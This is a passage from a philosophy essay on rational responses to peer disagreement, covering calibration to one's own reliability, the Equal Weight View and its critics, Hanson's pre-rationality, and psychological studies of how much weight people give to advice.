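The idealized model has a stranger consequence if the drug nearly always makes people reach the opposite of the right conclusion. The puzzle seems to Elena to prove that if Layla stayed away, so did Karla, so she becomes confident that this claim is false. She must then think that the puzzle supports the claim's being false. But if it does, then under the idealized model, someone with her drug problem should reverse that verdict and believe the claim is true. Elena therefore has to regard her belief as probably accurate but irrational. Christensen accepts this result. He thinks a sensible person will prefer accuracy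 in such odd situations.

### Third-person evidence and a first-person norm

If a peer's disagreement works like Christensen's drug, you can explain why you should change your mind without supposing that your peer has any authority over you. Chaturvedi and Kashyap defend this explanation in *Conciliation without Command* (*Synthese*, 2026) against Fabienne Peter's view. Peter argued in 2013 that peers who deliberate together are accountable to each other, and that a peer's claim gives you a reason to change your mind because of this relationship. She drew on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of demands. If you are standing on my foot, I can point out that pain is bad, but I also have the authority to demand that you move.

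Chaturvedi and Kashyap think that no such demand is necessary. A peer's disagreement is third-person evidence, available to anyone, about how reliable your reasoning has been. The requirement to respond to that evidence without assuming that you are right is what they call a first-person norm, a standard for governing your own beliefs. You would break it by assuming that you are right, even if nobody had a complaint against you.

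Chaturvedi and Kashyap support this with two cases. In the first, Gargi and Maitreyi are equally good logicians. Gargi is 0.9 confident that a certain conclusion follows from some premises, and Maitreyi is 0.1 confident. In the second, Gargi works alone, reaches 0.9, and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes her get such problems right only half the time. Chaturvedi and Kashyap say that Gargi should move to 0.5 in both cases and for the same reason. That reason can't be accountability to someone else, because she works alone in the second case.

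They add that you should take account of a dead colleague's contrary answer, even though the dead can't demand anything of you. A peer's answer can also give you information that a drug can't. Suppose the possible answers to a problem are 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28 and an equally reliable peer chooses 25. You should become less confident of 28, and you should now think 25 more likely than 23 or 29.

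This is a convincing reply to Peter's 2013 proposal, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap point out that Peter herself later compared a peer's dissent with learning about implicit bias. It is less effective against Marušić and White, who make an exception for drugs but not for a partner who can explain herself. The parallel with the drug shows only how confident Gargi should be until Maitreyi shows her which step she rejects. Chaturvedi and Kashyap also allow that people who reason together may have obligations to each other. They deny only that these obligations explain why Gargi should change her credence.

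### Following a policy and planning to follow it

Neither thermometer model explains why steadfasters find it natural to stay at 0.99. Schoenfield traces the disagreement to two ways of judging a policy for forming beliefs. You can ask how accurate your beliefs would be if you followed the policy, or how accurate they would be if you planned to follow it but might fail.

The first question favours staying steadfast. Suppose that on Sunday, the day before her flight, Aisha considers how to respond to whatever she learns on Monday. She thinks it 99 percent likely that she will have enough fuel if the gauges give certain readings. Supposing that she will also be short of oxygen doesn't change this, since hypoxia doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for updating, when you learn something you adopt the credence you previously had on the supposition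 that it was true. Greaves and Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, following this rule gives the best expected accuracy. By this rule, if Aisha sees those readings on Monday, her credence that she has enough fuel should be 0.99, even if she also learns that she is hypoxic.

Christensen once suggested a way for calibrationists to avoid this result. In the air, Aisha learns "my reasoning is impaired now", which may affect her differently from the impersonal fact that Aisha's reasoning is impaired on Monday. Schoenfield replies that this difference doesn't change which policy looks best on Sunday, because at that point Aisha can infer from the prospect of learning "I am impaired now" on Monday only that she will be impaired on Monday.

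The second question has a different answer. Schoenfield compares it to planning a holiday. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than camping, but if you plan one, you will probably end up moping at home. Similarly, if Aisha plans to be 0.99 confident of whatever the gauges support, she will probably end up 0.99 confident of whatever she thinks they support, and at her altitude she will be wrong half the time.

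The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how much this matters. Suppose Aisha plans to have credence x in whichever conclusion she reaches, and her conclusions are right with probability r. Her expected score is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = r(1 − r) + (x − r)².

She can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on her reliability. The second term is zero only when x equals r, so she does best by planning to match her credence to her reliability. Schoenfield shows that the same holds for every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning any measure on which a coherent thinker always expects her own credences to score best.

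The table applies the formula to four pilots. The reliabilities in the two middle rows are invented.

| Pilot | How often her conclusions are right | Score if she always followed the evidence correctly | Score if she plans on 0.99 | Score if she plans to match her reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tired | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mildly hypoxic | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
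| Hypoxic, like Aisha | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

A compromise does worse too. If Aisha plans on a credence of 0.7, her expected score is 0.29. Schoenfield also counts this as an argument against Kelly's Total Evidence View.

Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia affects Aisha's calculation but not her ability to remember the warning and adjust for it, which may be optimistic about a pilot short of oxygen. She also assumes that someone who plans to be steadfast will trust her own calculation. If Aisha instead gave up and stayed at 0.5, the two plans would do equally well.

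The formula also compares only plans that give the same credence to whichever conclusion you reach. In the earlier example, where 95 percent of flights had enough fuel and Aisha's calculations were right 70 percent of the time, planning to be 0.7 confident in her conclusion gives an expected score of 0.21. She would do better to ignore her calculation and stay 0.95 confident that she had enough fuel, which gives about 0.05. The best plan uses both the starting odds and the calculation, and scores slightly better still.

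### Does this explain the conflict?

Schoenfield's distinction helps explain why both standpoints are attractive. From the first-person standpoint, Aisha asks how much fuel she has, and the answer depends on the gauges. From the third-person standpoint, she asks how well a pilot in her condition will read them. The table shows that the standpoints agree when she is as reliable as her evidence is strong, and differ more as she becomes less reliable. It also shows how her hypoxia can matter without being evidence about the fuel, because it is evidence about which plan is likely to work.

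But the distinction doesn't settle which of the two questions determines what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield claims only that something like planning underlies one deep and important notion of rationality. A steadfaster could agree that Aisha should plan to calibrate, but regard this as advice for coping with a weakness. Someone who can never stop at one biscuit is wise not to buy a packet, but that doesn't show anything is wrong with eating one. Schoenfield herself says that wishful thinkers' unsupported beliefs are irrational even if the thinkers can't help having them.

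Still, the steadfast policy gives Aisha little help in the air. She can't calibrate only when her calculation is wrong and stay at 0.99 when it is right, because her only guide to whether it is right is the calculation itself. If she tries, she will stay at 0.99 whenever she feels sure of her answer, including when she is mistaken. So calibration is the better policy for someone deciding what to believe, even if 0.99 correctly describes how strongly the gauges support the conclusion.

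### Objections to calibration

Some critics deny that the warning should affect Aisha's belief about the fuel at all. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that evidence of your own mistakes is sometimes directly relevant. For example, if you are studying whether people often misjudge statistics, signs that you have misjudged some are useful data. But he finds it hard to see how such evidence could be even indirectly relevant to a hypothesis about something else, such as fuel.

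A critic who takes this line has to say what Aisha should think about her own reasoning. She could remain 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that the gauges support this. The paper *Evidence* calls philosophers "splitters" if they see no rational connection between the two opinions. Splitting avoids any conflict with conditionalization, but if a passenger asked Aisha why she was so sure about the fuel, she could only point to readings that, for all she knew, showed the opposite.

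In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield argues that taking the comparison with instruments seriously creates a problem for calibrationists. Suppose that Aisha's calculation is an instrument for finding out what the gauge readings support. When she learns that it is no better than chance, she should return to the opinion she had before using it. To end up at 0.5, she must therefore have started out undecided about whether the readings support "enough fuel" or "not enough". But then she should also have been undecided about the fuel after seeing the readings but before doing the calculation. In that case, the readings by themselves support neither answer, and if Aisha realises this, she can't sensibly conclude from her calculation that they support one.

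Schoenfield suggests avoiding the problem by distinguishing two kinds of opinion. Your instantaneous opinion is what you would say within a few seconds, and your reflective opinion is what you would say after thinking for as long as you liked. Before calculating, Aisha has no instantaneous opinion about what the readings show. She learns her reflective opinion by calculating, and she normally treats it as an expert's. She learns from the warning that it isn't an expert's at this altitude. She is then unsure how far to trust her reflective opinion, but she doesn't need to be unsure about what is rational. Schoenfield offers this as a model of how people like her respond to such warnings, and doesn't claim that it describes an ideally rational thinker.

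Calibration also depends on having a sound estimate of your own reliability. Aisha's case is unusually favourable, because she knows how often pilots at her altitude get the answer right. Christensen describes Dex, who has taken the same drug as Carmen and has the same record of mistakes under its influence. Dex thinks he is too strong-minded for drugs to affect him and puts his past mistakes down to bad luck. He applies the Simple Thermometer Model, judges himself to be an excellent thermometer, and remains extremely confident. Christensen blames Dex's arrogance and not the model, which can only use the estimate he supplies. Someone who overrates their judgment can therefore follow the model carefully and hardly ever change their mind.

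## Does self-trust license dogmatism?

Dex corrects his judgment by the same rule as Carmen and stays sure of himself. He is dogmatic in that his confidence hardly responds to evidence against him. Defenders of equal weight suspect that any view letting you favour your own judgment over a peer's would excuse people like Dex. They object that such a view lets you manufacture evidence that you are the better judge, dismiss critics by assuming they are wrong, and cling to opinions you hold only by accident of birth or schooling.

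### Keeping your own score

The objection about manufactured evidence is Elga's main argument for the Equal Weight View. You and a friend watch a horse race, and beforehand you think she judges races as well as you do. You become confident that Horse A won, she becomes equally confident that Horse B won, and nobody tells you the result. If you could now reasonably be 70 percent confident that you are right, you would have some evidence that you are the better judge, just from learning that she disagrees. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that a long series of races makes this obvious.

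Suppose you and another person disagree about who won each of ten races, and you never learn the results. If you score each race by your own verdict, you win 10–0. If you instead give yourself a 70 percent chance of being right each time, you should expect to have won about 7–3, and you should be 85 percent sure that you were right more often than she was. After 100 such races you would be more than 99.99 percent sure, assuming that being right about one race has no bearing on the next. But you have only compared your answers with hers. She can do the same calculation and become just as sure that she is the better judge. If you give the two answers equal weight, you expect a draw however many races you watch.

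Elga borrows the name "bootstrapping" from an objection to reliabilism, the theory that you can gain knowledge by a reliable method without knowing that it is reliable. If looking at a red wall were enough for you to know that it is red, you could look at many walls, note each time that you had seen the colour correctly, and conclude that your colour vision is excellent, even though you had checked your eyesight only against itself. Elga adds that even if you did judge the races better than your friend, you couldn't learn this by comparing your verdicts with hers.

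One reply draws on Enoch's distinction between two reasons for demoting someone. *Not just a truthometer* holds that you demote your friend because Horse A won the first race and she denied it, Horse C won the second and she denied that, and so on. Someone who gets ten races wrong is a poor judge of races, so the conclusion no longer looks absurd.

This answers the complaint that you are inferring your superiority from mere disagreement, but it doesn't show that you are entitled to the ten premises about who was right. Extending the earlier calculation about demotion shows how much depends on those premises. As before, your peer is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, but now she contradicts you ten times in a row.

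| Your credence in your own answer each time, before she speaks | Chance that she is a good judge after ten disagreements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 27,000 |

As with a single disagreement, you need a checked record to justify starting at 0.9. If your only evidence is that your horse seemed clearly ahead each time, she can use the same calculation against you. If her record is as good and as well documented as yours, you had no reason to start with a 50% chance that she was a guesser, so the table doesn't apply.

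Kelly agrees with Elga that someone who gives his own view extra weight because it is his could become sure that he is the better judge through disagreements that arose only because he kept judging badly. But Kelly denies that his Total Evidence View has this result. It doesn't require you to be more than 50 percent confident that you are right whenever a peer disagrees, and in some disputes it implies that the mistake is probably yours.

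Kelly also thinks Elga makes it too hard to learn that someone isn't your peer. Suppose a classmate strikes you as sensible at the first meeting of a seminar. Over the term you disagree often, and his arguments and his answers to objections seem weak. By the end you no longer consider him a peer, though your only grounds are how he handled the questions you disagreed about. Kelly says this can be reasonable if his answers really were weak. It is much less reasonable if they only seemed weak because you were too attached to your own conclusions to see their merit, and Kelly admits that it may be very hard to tell which has happened.

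You have more evidence in the seminar than at the racecourse. You have heard your classmate argue, and you may have noticed him dodge a question or contradict what he said the week before. Someone with no opinion on the topic could have noticed that too. At the races you have only two lists of verdicts, and a 10–0 score that you kept yourself adds no further evidence.

### Begging the question

When you score yourself 10–0, you use your verdict on each race to judge the person who disputes it, which the Independence rule forbids. To follow the rule, you have to set your disputed reasoning aside. Elga does this by asking what you believe about your friend now, leaving that reasoning out. He doesn't ask what you thought of her before you made up your mind about the question, because you may have done that years before you met her. He compares this to knowing Jennifer Lopez both from the tabloids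 and from meeting her, and being asked what you think of her apart from what the tabloids say. In the same way, you can easily say how good your friend is at arithmetic apart from tonight's bill.

Kelly objects that this throws away good evidence. Suppose you and a peer study the same evidence about a claim. You correctly conclude that the claim is unlikely and give it a credence of 0.2, while your peer misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If you both move to 0.5, you change your credence as much as he does, though only he made a mistake. More generally, Justin says that when you have reason to doubt your reasoning but your original evidence still supports your view, you seem to ignore part of your evidence whether or not you revise the view.

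Kelly imagines a mathematician with a valid proof of a famous conjecture. Her colleagues fail to appreciate the reason the proof gives her to believe the conjecture, but Kelly still thinks she must lose some confidence when the first colleague rejects it. If she could ignore the first, she would be just as certain when she met the second and could ignore the second too, and so on through the whole profession. But it would be unreasonable to remain practically certain after every mathematician had examined the proof and rejected it. Giving a colleague's opinion no weight would also mean treating it as certain that the colleague had made the mistake.

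Suppose two mathematicians each show a proof to colleagues, who check it independently and are each 90 percent accurate at judging whether a proof is valid. The first mathematician starts out 0.99 confident that her proof is valid, because that is how strongly the proof seems to her to support its conclusion. The second starts at 0.90, because she is no better at checking proofs than her colleagues are.

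| Colleagues who have rejected the proof | Credence that it is valid, starting from 0.99 | Credence that it is valid, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The starting point matters a great deal after one rejection but hardly at all after four. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers will outweigh almost any original evidence, and his view and the Equal Weight View then lead to practically the same conclusion. Elga likewise says that if you get one answer to an arithmetic problem and 99 peers independently get another, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

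So Kelly's view doesn't license unlimited stubbornness, even for someone with a valid proof, but it offers less help to people who want to know whether they are being stubborn. A mathematician with a subtle mistake on page three would also think her proof deserved 0.99. Kelly replies that good and bad reasoning can feel the same without being equally justified. He is right, but the mathematician, like Aisha in the cockpit, can only check her reasoning by relying on that same reasoning. Independence is a better rule for her to follow, even if Kelly is right that the valid proof justifies more confidence than the flawed one.

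### A starting point you might not have had

Many people reason carefully from assumptions they would not have made if they had grown up somewhere else. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Cohen noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford thought the distinction important, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. He couldn't believe this was an accident. If Cohen would have held the opposite opinion had he studied at Harvard, his holding this one seems a poor reason to favour it.

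Robin Hanson turned this worry into a mathematical argument. A prior is the credence someone has in a claim before seeing any evidence about it. Two people can see the same evidence, update on it perfectly, and still disagree because they had different priors. Standard models leave out people's beliefs about where their priors came from, which Hanson (2006) adds in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* and calls "pre-priors". He then requires a person's prior and pre-prior to fit together, a condition he calls pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains this condition as treating the details of how you came to exist like any other evidence. Whatever prior you had received, it should equal the probability your pre-prior gives the claim, assuming you received that prior.

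For example, suppose a coin toss before your birth set your prior that most strangers are honest. It landed heads, which gave you a prior of 0.8, and tails would have given you 0.2. If you think the coin had nothing to do with how honest strangers are, your probability that most strangers are honest must be the same given heads as given tails. But pre-rationality requires it to be 0.8 given heads and 0.2 given tails. You could meet that requirement only by holding the silly belief that the coin would have landed tails exactly when strangers were less likely to be honest.

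Hanson proves that people who satisfy pre-rationality must believe that their own priors would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different, and that variations in other people's priors don't otherwise track those chances. Two such people who agree enough about how their priors arose must therefore share a prior. This matters because, as Hanson reports in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, honest truth-seekers who share priors should not knowingly disagree. Elga notes that his own method of setting aside disputed reasoning resembles Hanson's pre-priors.

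Hanson criticizes people who have no basis for believing that their priors came from a process substantially better at tracking the truth than the one that produced everyone else's. He allows that an accident of birth can give someone more reliable beliefs. A student who learned at school that the Earth goes round the Sun would have believed the opposite if she had been born in 1400. She needn't become less confident, because she can point to telescopes and space probes to explain why modern schools are more reliable on the subject.

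A better reply is that you need some credences to judge which process is better, and those credences must come from somewhere. If your pre-prior is also an accident, it needs the same defence as your prior, and so on without end. If it isn't an accident, Hanson needs to explain where it comes from. His requirement also doesn't specify how to correct a violation once you find one. In the coin example, it leaves open whether your credence should be 0.8, 0.2 or something between. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* raises a similar worry about two AIs that agree about how they came to exist but disagree about whether one AI's lottery ticket will win. By Hanson's definition they can't both be pre-rational, but that answer alone seems unsatisfactory.

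This reply makes it reasonable to keep using a starting point that you can't justify from scratch, but not to favour it over a rival's that you know to be equally accidental. If you tell yourself that you were the lucky one because you went to Oxford, your opponent can tell herself the same about Harvard.

Kelly also uses Cohen's observation to argue that if a hundred students hold a view because one professor held it, their agreement adds little to the evidence that the professor's opinion already provided. Cohen should therefore discount the size of both camps, including his own. Kelly doesn't think it is bad to believe what your teachers believe, since they may assess the arguments better than you do.

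### Does equal weight ask too much?

Kelly objects that equal weight makes reasonable belief too easy to acquire. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but you and a peer both misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. You then split the difference. If conciliating is enough to make a belief reasonable, you are now both reasonable in having a credence of 0.8, although neither of you has noticed the mistake.

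*Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (2019) finds three kinds of reply in the literature, one of which is that only people whose beliefs were already rational have to conciliate. Another option, close to Christensen's answer to Kelly, is that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable belief. Kelly objects that two peers could then end up with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet only one would be reasonable. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that giving a peer equal weight can be a way of respecting all your evidence. It defends this fully for people who started at the right credence, but accepts that the case is more complicated for those who didn't.

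A more common worry is that equal weight leads to widespread scepticism. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly every important question in politics, philosophy and religion. If they are your peers, it seems you must suspend judgment on all these questions, which Elga's critics consider spineless. Some conciliationists accept this scepticism. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Jonathan Matheson is willing to accept it both in idealised disputes between two peers and in everyday ones.

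Elga thinks the sceptical conclusion doesn't follow, because few of your opponents on such questions are your peers in his sense. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it if they disagree. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's view.

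Elga rejects the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of it. He answers that if she set aside so much of her outlook, there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. It would be like asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from your belief that the Earth exists. The Equal Weight View would then give Ann no definite instruction.

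Elga successfully defends equal weight against the charge of spinelessness, but his defense risks allowing dogmatism again. Ann has lowered her opinion of Beth by scoring a series of disputes according to her own views, which is what Elga found absurd in the racecourse case. The difference is that you began with a reason to regard your friend at the racecourse as a peer. Ann never had a reason to regard Beth as a peer about ethics, so the rule doesn't require her to give Beth's view equal weight. Elga accepts that the people you consider peers will tend to be those who already agree with you, and that if you think someone has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident. He denies that this lets people ignore opposing views, because everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and people whose outlooks differ only a little should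 often change their views a lot. He is right, but people most need a check on their own judgment in the deepest disputes, and equal weight provides hardly any check there.

The neatest objection to the Equal Weight View is that it undermines itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does must become less confident of it. Suppose a conciliationist has a credence of 0.9 in the view and meets an equally able critic whose credence is 0.1. She should move to 0.5 by her own rule. She would then have to respond to disagreements by a rule that she thinks is as likely to be false as true. She could exempt the rule itself, but it would be awkward to let people favour their own opinions about the rule while forbidding them to do so on everything else.

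The objection shows that a conciliationist can't be very sure of her theory, but not that the theory is false. A valid proof that every mathematician rejects is still valid, though its author should doubt it. Kelly's view has a milder form of the same problem, because he also thinks that a peer's disagreement should usually lower your confidence somewhat, and he has able critics too. The objection also doesn't justify giving your own judgment extra weight, since being unsure how far to move towards a peer's view is not a reason to stay where you are.

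### A value other than truth

Pasnau (2014), in *Disagreement and the value of self-trust*, argues that the controversy over disagreement has lasted so long because people value self-trust intrinsically, and philosophers have failed to notice the influence of this. If only strictly epistemic considerations count, the defenders of equal weight may often be right that you should suspend judgment. But their critics are right that always yielding in this way is somehow undesirable, and Pasnau thinks this can affect what you ought to believe all things considered.

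Philosophers often express Fricker's objection to this proposal by saying that anything without a bearing on truth is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. If someone offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, the offer gives you a reason to want that belief but no reason to think it is true. Pasnau notes that self-trust passes at least one prominent test for being the right kind of reason, though he puts little weight on this because the distinction is so murky.

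*Principles of disagreement, the practical case for epistemic self-trust* (2020) argues that rules requiring you to revise your beliefs after a disagreement conflict with one kind of self-trust. The rules forbid you to go on relying on the practices that produced the disputed belief, while this kind of self-trust consists in being optimistic about those practices.

Even if Pasnau is right about the value of self-trust, that value can't make a judgment more likely to be correct. Suppose three colleagues have rejected the mathematician's proof. Self-trust may be a good reason to defend it at the next conference or spend another year on it, and mathematics may benefit from such persistence. It isn't a reason to bet her house that the proof is valid. She can persist without being confident that she is right, and whatever is wrong with dogmatism concerns her confidence.

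### Telling a crank from a careful dissenter

Cranks and careful dissenters can be hard to tell apart because both are persistent. One of each might offer a proof of a famous conjecture, have it rejected by several reviewers, and give the same argument: "I have checked the proof and it is valid. The reviewers say it isn't. So I trust them less than I did." You can tell which of them is dogmatic by asking what evidence would lower each one's confidence, and by how much.

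Suppose both say they are 0.7 confident, and a new reviewer, who is right about proofs 90 percent of the time, is about to give her verdict. The dissenter says she will move to 0.95 if the reviewer accepts the proof and to 0.21 if the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer's record supports both figures. The crank says he will also move to 0.95 if the reviewer accepts it, but will stay at 0.7 if she rejects it, because reviewers can't follow new ideas.

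The crank's answer is incoherent. Your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have after each possible verdict, weighted by how likely that verdict is. The dissenter thinks there is a 66 percent chance of acceptance, and her average is 0.7. With the same chance of acceptance, the crank's average is about 0.87. If reviewers can't tell good proofs from bad ones, he shouldn't become more confident when one of them accepts his.

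A cleverer crank might say that reviewers reject nearly everything unorthodox. Suppose they accept only 10 percent of valid proofs from outsiders and 1 percent of invalid ones. He can then coherently say that an acceptance would raise his confidence in his proof from 0.7 to 0.96, while a rejection would lower it only to 0.68. Some real dissenters are in this position. But ten independent rejections should lower his confidence to 0.47. He also needs evidence of the reviewers' prejudice other than their having rejected his proof. A dissenter might know, for example, that all ten reviewers learned the same objection from the same professor, in which case their ten rejections count for little more than one.

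Syndicate warns that people who hold firm against their peers risk falling back on claims that they have unique private evidence or that everyone else is systematically misled. Either claim can be true, and a dissenter who makes one can describe her evidence so that others can examine it, and can say what would convince her that her critics were not misled. If she can't say what would convince her, she has made her confidence immune to evidence.

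The test measures only whether someone's confidence responds to evidence, not whether they started in the right place. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* describes two people who know almost nothing about economics arguing over whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens the currency. Both could give sensible answers about what would change their minds, but both should suspend judgment because neither has the level of competence that holding firm requires.

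The test works best if people answer before the evidence arrives, because almost anyone can explain away a verdict afterwards. They also have to do what they said they would. If the dissenter said that one rejection would lower her confidence to 0.21, and she is still at 0.7 after three rejections and no new evidence in her favour, she has become dogmatic, even if her proof is valid.

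## Do people already give their own opinions too much weight?

How dogmatic someone is depends partly on how much they change their view when evidence goes against it, and psychologists have measured something close to this since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, you estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then see another person's estimate and may revise your own. You usually don't meet this adviser or hear their reasons.

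Researchers express how far you moved as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If you first guess 100, the adviser says 140 and your final answer is 112, you have moved 12 of the 40 units between you, so you gave the advice a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice would be a weight of 0, and adopting it fully would be 1. The usual benchmark for an adviser who seems no better or worse than you is 0.5, which means splitting the difference.

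### How far people move

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they were willing to pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. People also formed opinions of their advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

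Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Across 53 articles covering 129 samples and 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.39. It was 0.48 when the experimenters described the adviser as a good source, such as an expert, and 0.37 when they gave a neutral description. Men and women discounted advice about equally. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a wider range of tasks, including games in which players can copy one another's choices, and found 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew and four in which they made too much.

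An average can hide what individuals do. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend to keep their own number, adopt the adviser's, or average the two. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, the most recent meta-analysis, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and treats declining advice, adopting it and compromising as separate decisions. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it outright.

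### What discounting costs

Suppose that you and an adviser make equally accurate estimates, that neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, and that your errors are independent. If you give your own estimate a weight of w and the adviser's a weight of 1 − w, the combined estimate has

w² + (1 − w)²

times the error variance (the average squared error) of a single estimate. Averaging equally leaves 0.50 of the variance, because your errors often point in opposite directions and partly cancel. A 70/30 average leaves 0.58. The last column below assumes you have eight such advisers and divide the remaining weight equally among them.

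| Weight on your own estimate | Error variance left with one adviser | Error variance left with eight advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The third row corresponds to the average weight of 0.39 that people give to advice. With one adviser, this weight adds almost no error, so a mild preference for your own number isn't a serious mistake. But few people apply the average weight every time. If three out of ten answers ignore the advice, six move halfway and one adopts it, the average weight is 0.40. If people ignore good and bad advice equally often, these answers keep 0.70 of the error variance on average, rather than the 0.52 they would keep if each used the average weight.

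Giving your own opinion too much weight also loses you more accuracy as the number of advisers grows. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If you keep 70 percent of the weight for yourself, eight advisers help you barely more than one does, although an equal average of all nine estimates would have only 0.11 of the variance of a single estimate.

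People who choose one estimate are often trying to pick the better judge. Soll and Larrick compared choosing with averaging, using a model based on how likely you are to identify the more accurate person, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how far their errors overlap. They were surprised to find that averaging was more effective. For example, if one person's typical error is twice the other's and their errors are independent, averaging still beats choosing unless you can identify the better judge at least 92 percent of the time.

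If you knew exactly how much more accurate one of you was, you could do better still with a weighted average. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, point out that people often use such an average, which earlier comparisons had left out. In the case just described, the best weights are 80/20 in favour of the better judge. So giving your own estimate extra weight can be right if you really are more accurate.

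Not everyone can be right to give other people's estimates less weight than their own. If you should give my estimate a weight of 0.3 because you are the better judge, I should give yours 0.7, and the average of the two weights is 0.5. When participants advise one another and the average weight they give to advice is well below 0.5, some of them must be overrating themselves, even if nobody can tell which.

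### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that you know the reasons for your own estimate but not the adviser's. You remember driving between the two cities in about three hours, but the adviser gives you only a figure. The rival explanation is that people favour themselves, because they think they are better judges or prefer their own opinions.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports a 2011 experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, despite identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. So they knew they could average. But both explanations predict this result, because someone combining two strangers' estimates doesn't know either stranger's reasons and has no opinion of their own to favour.

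Morin and colleagues describe experiments that separate the explanations better. Participants saw somebody else's opinion falsely presented as their own, and they still gave it too much weight, although they had never had any reasons for it. So people can discount advice without knowing the reasons for the opinion they favor, though knowing them may contribute. The result also counts against the idea that people simply get stuck on the first number they think of.

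Wedgwood suggests that you may favour your own moral intuitions because they guide your reasoning directly. The experiments are awkward for this suggestion, since participants favoured numbers that had never struck them as true. Numerical guesses aren't moral intuitions, so the experiments don't refute him, but they show that people can favour an opinion merely because they think it is theirs. Someone who feels that their own view deserves extra weight should ask whether they have any other reason for the feeling.

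In three studies with 793 participants, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, found that people high in agency, a personality dimension that covers assertiveness and getting things done, took less advice. Their higher opinion of their own competence accounted for the link. If that opinion is accurate, they may be right to take less advice. Morin and colleagues discuss a model in which discounting advice is rational for anyone who believes they are more reliable than others. They object that the model doesn't explain why people would believe this about topics on which nobody in the experiment is especially competent.

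Distrust may be a better reason for discounting advice. Jaquiery (2021) argues that discounting can be a rational response to the risk that advice is misleading, careless or misunderstood. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of the same thesis, he accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that outside the experiment, being too trusting can end very badly. This could explain the habit, but it doesn't justify discounting your friend's opinion at the restaurant, where you know her record and she has no reason to mislead you. Morin and colleagues also doubt that distrust explains the experimental results, because participants usually see an estimate that nobody was trying to persuade them of. Participants seem to trust one another more in tasks where people know that others will see their answers.

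### Bias and noise in your own judgment

Machuca doubts that personal information can often give you a reason to favor your own view over a peer's, and draws on psychological research to argue that you probably don't know enough about yourself to consider yourself an exception to all this.

Much of Machuca's evidence concerns the bias blind spot, the tendency to see yourself as less prone to bias than other people are. People judge whether others are biased by looking at their behaviour, but they check themselves by looking inward, where they find no trace of bias because it mostly works unconsciously. Machuca cites an experiment by Pronin and Kugler (2007) in which some observers saw other participants' reports of their own thoughts. Most of these observers accepted the reports as faithful, yet they attributed about as much bias to the participants as observers who hadn't seen the reports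 did.

An invented example shows how little you learn by searching your own thoughts for bias. Suppose 40 percent of people in disputes like yours are biased. When they search their thoughts, 90 percent of the biased people find no sign of bias, compared with 98 percent of the others. If you search and find nothing, the chance that you are biased falls only from 40 percent to 38 percent.

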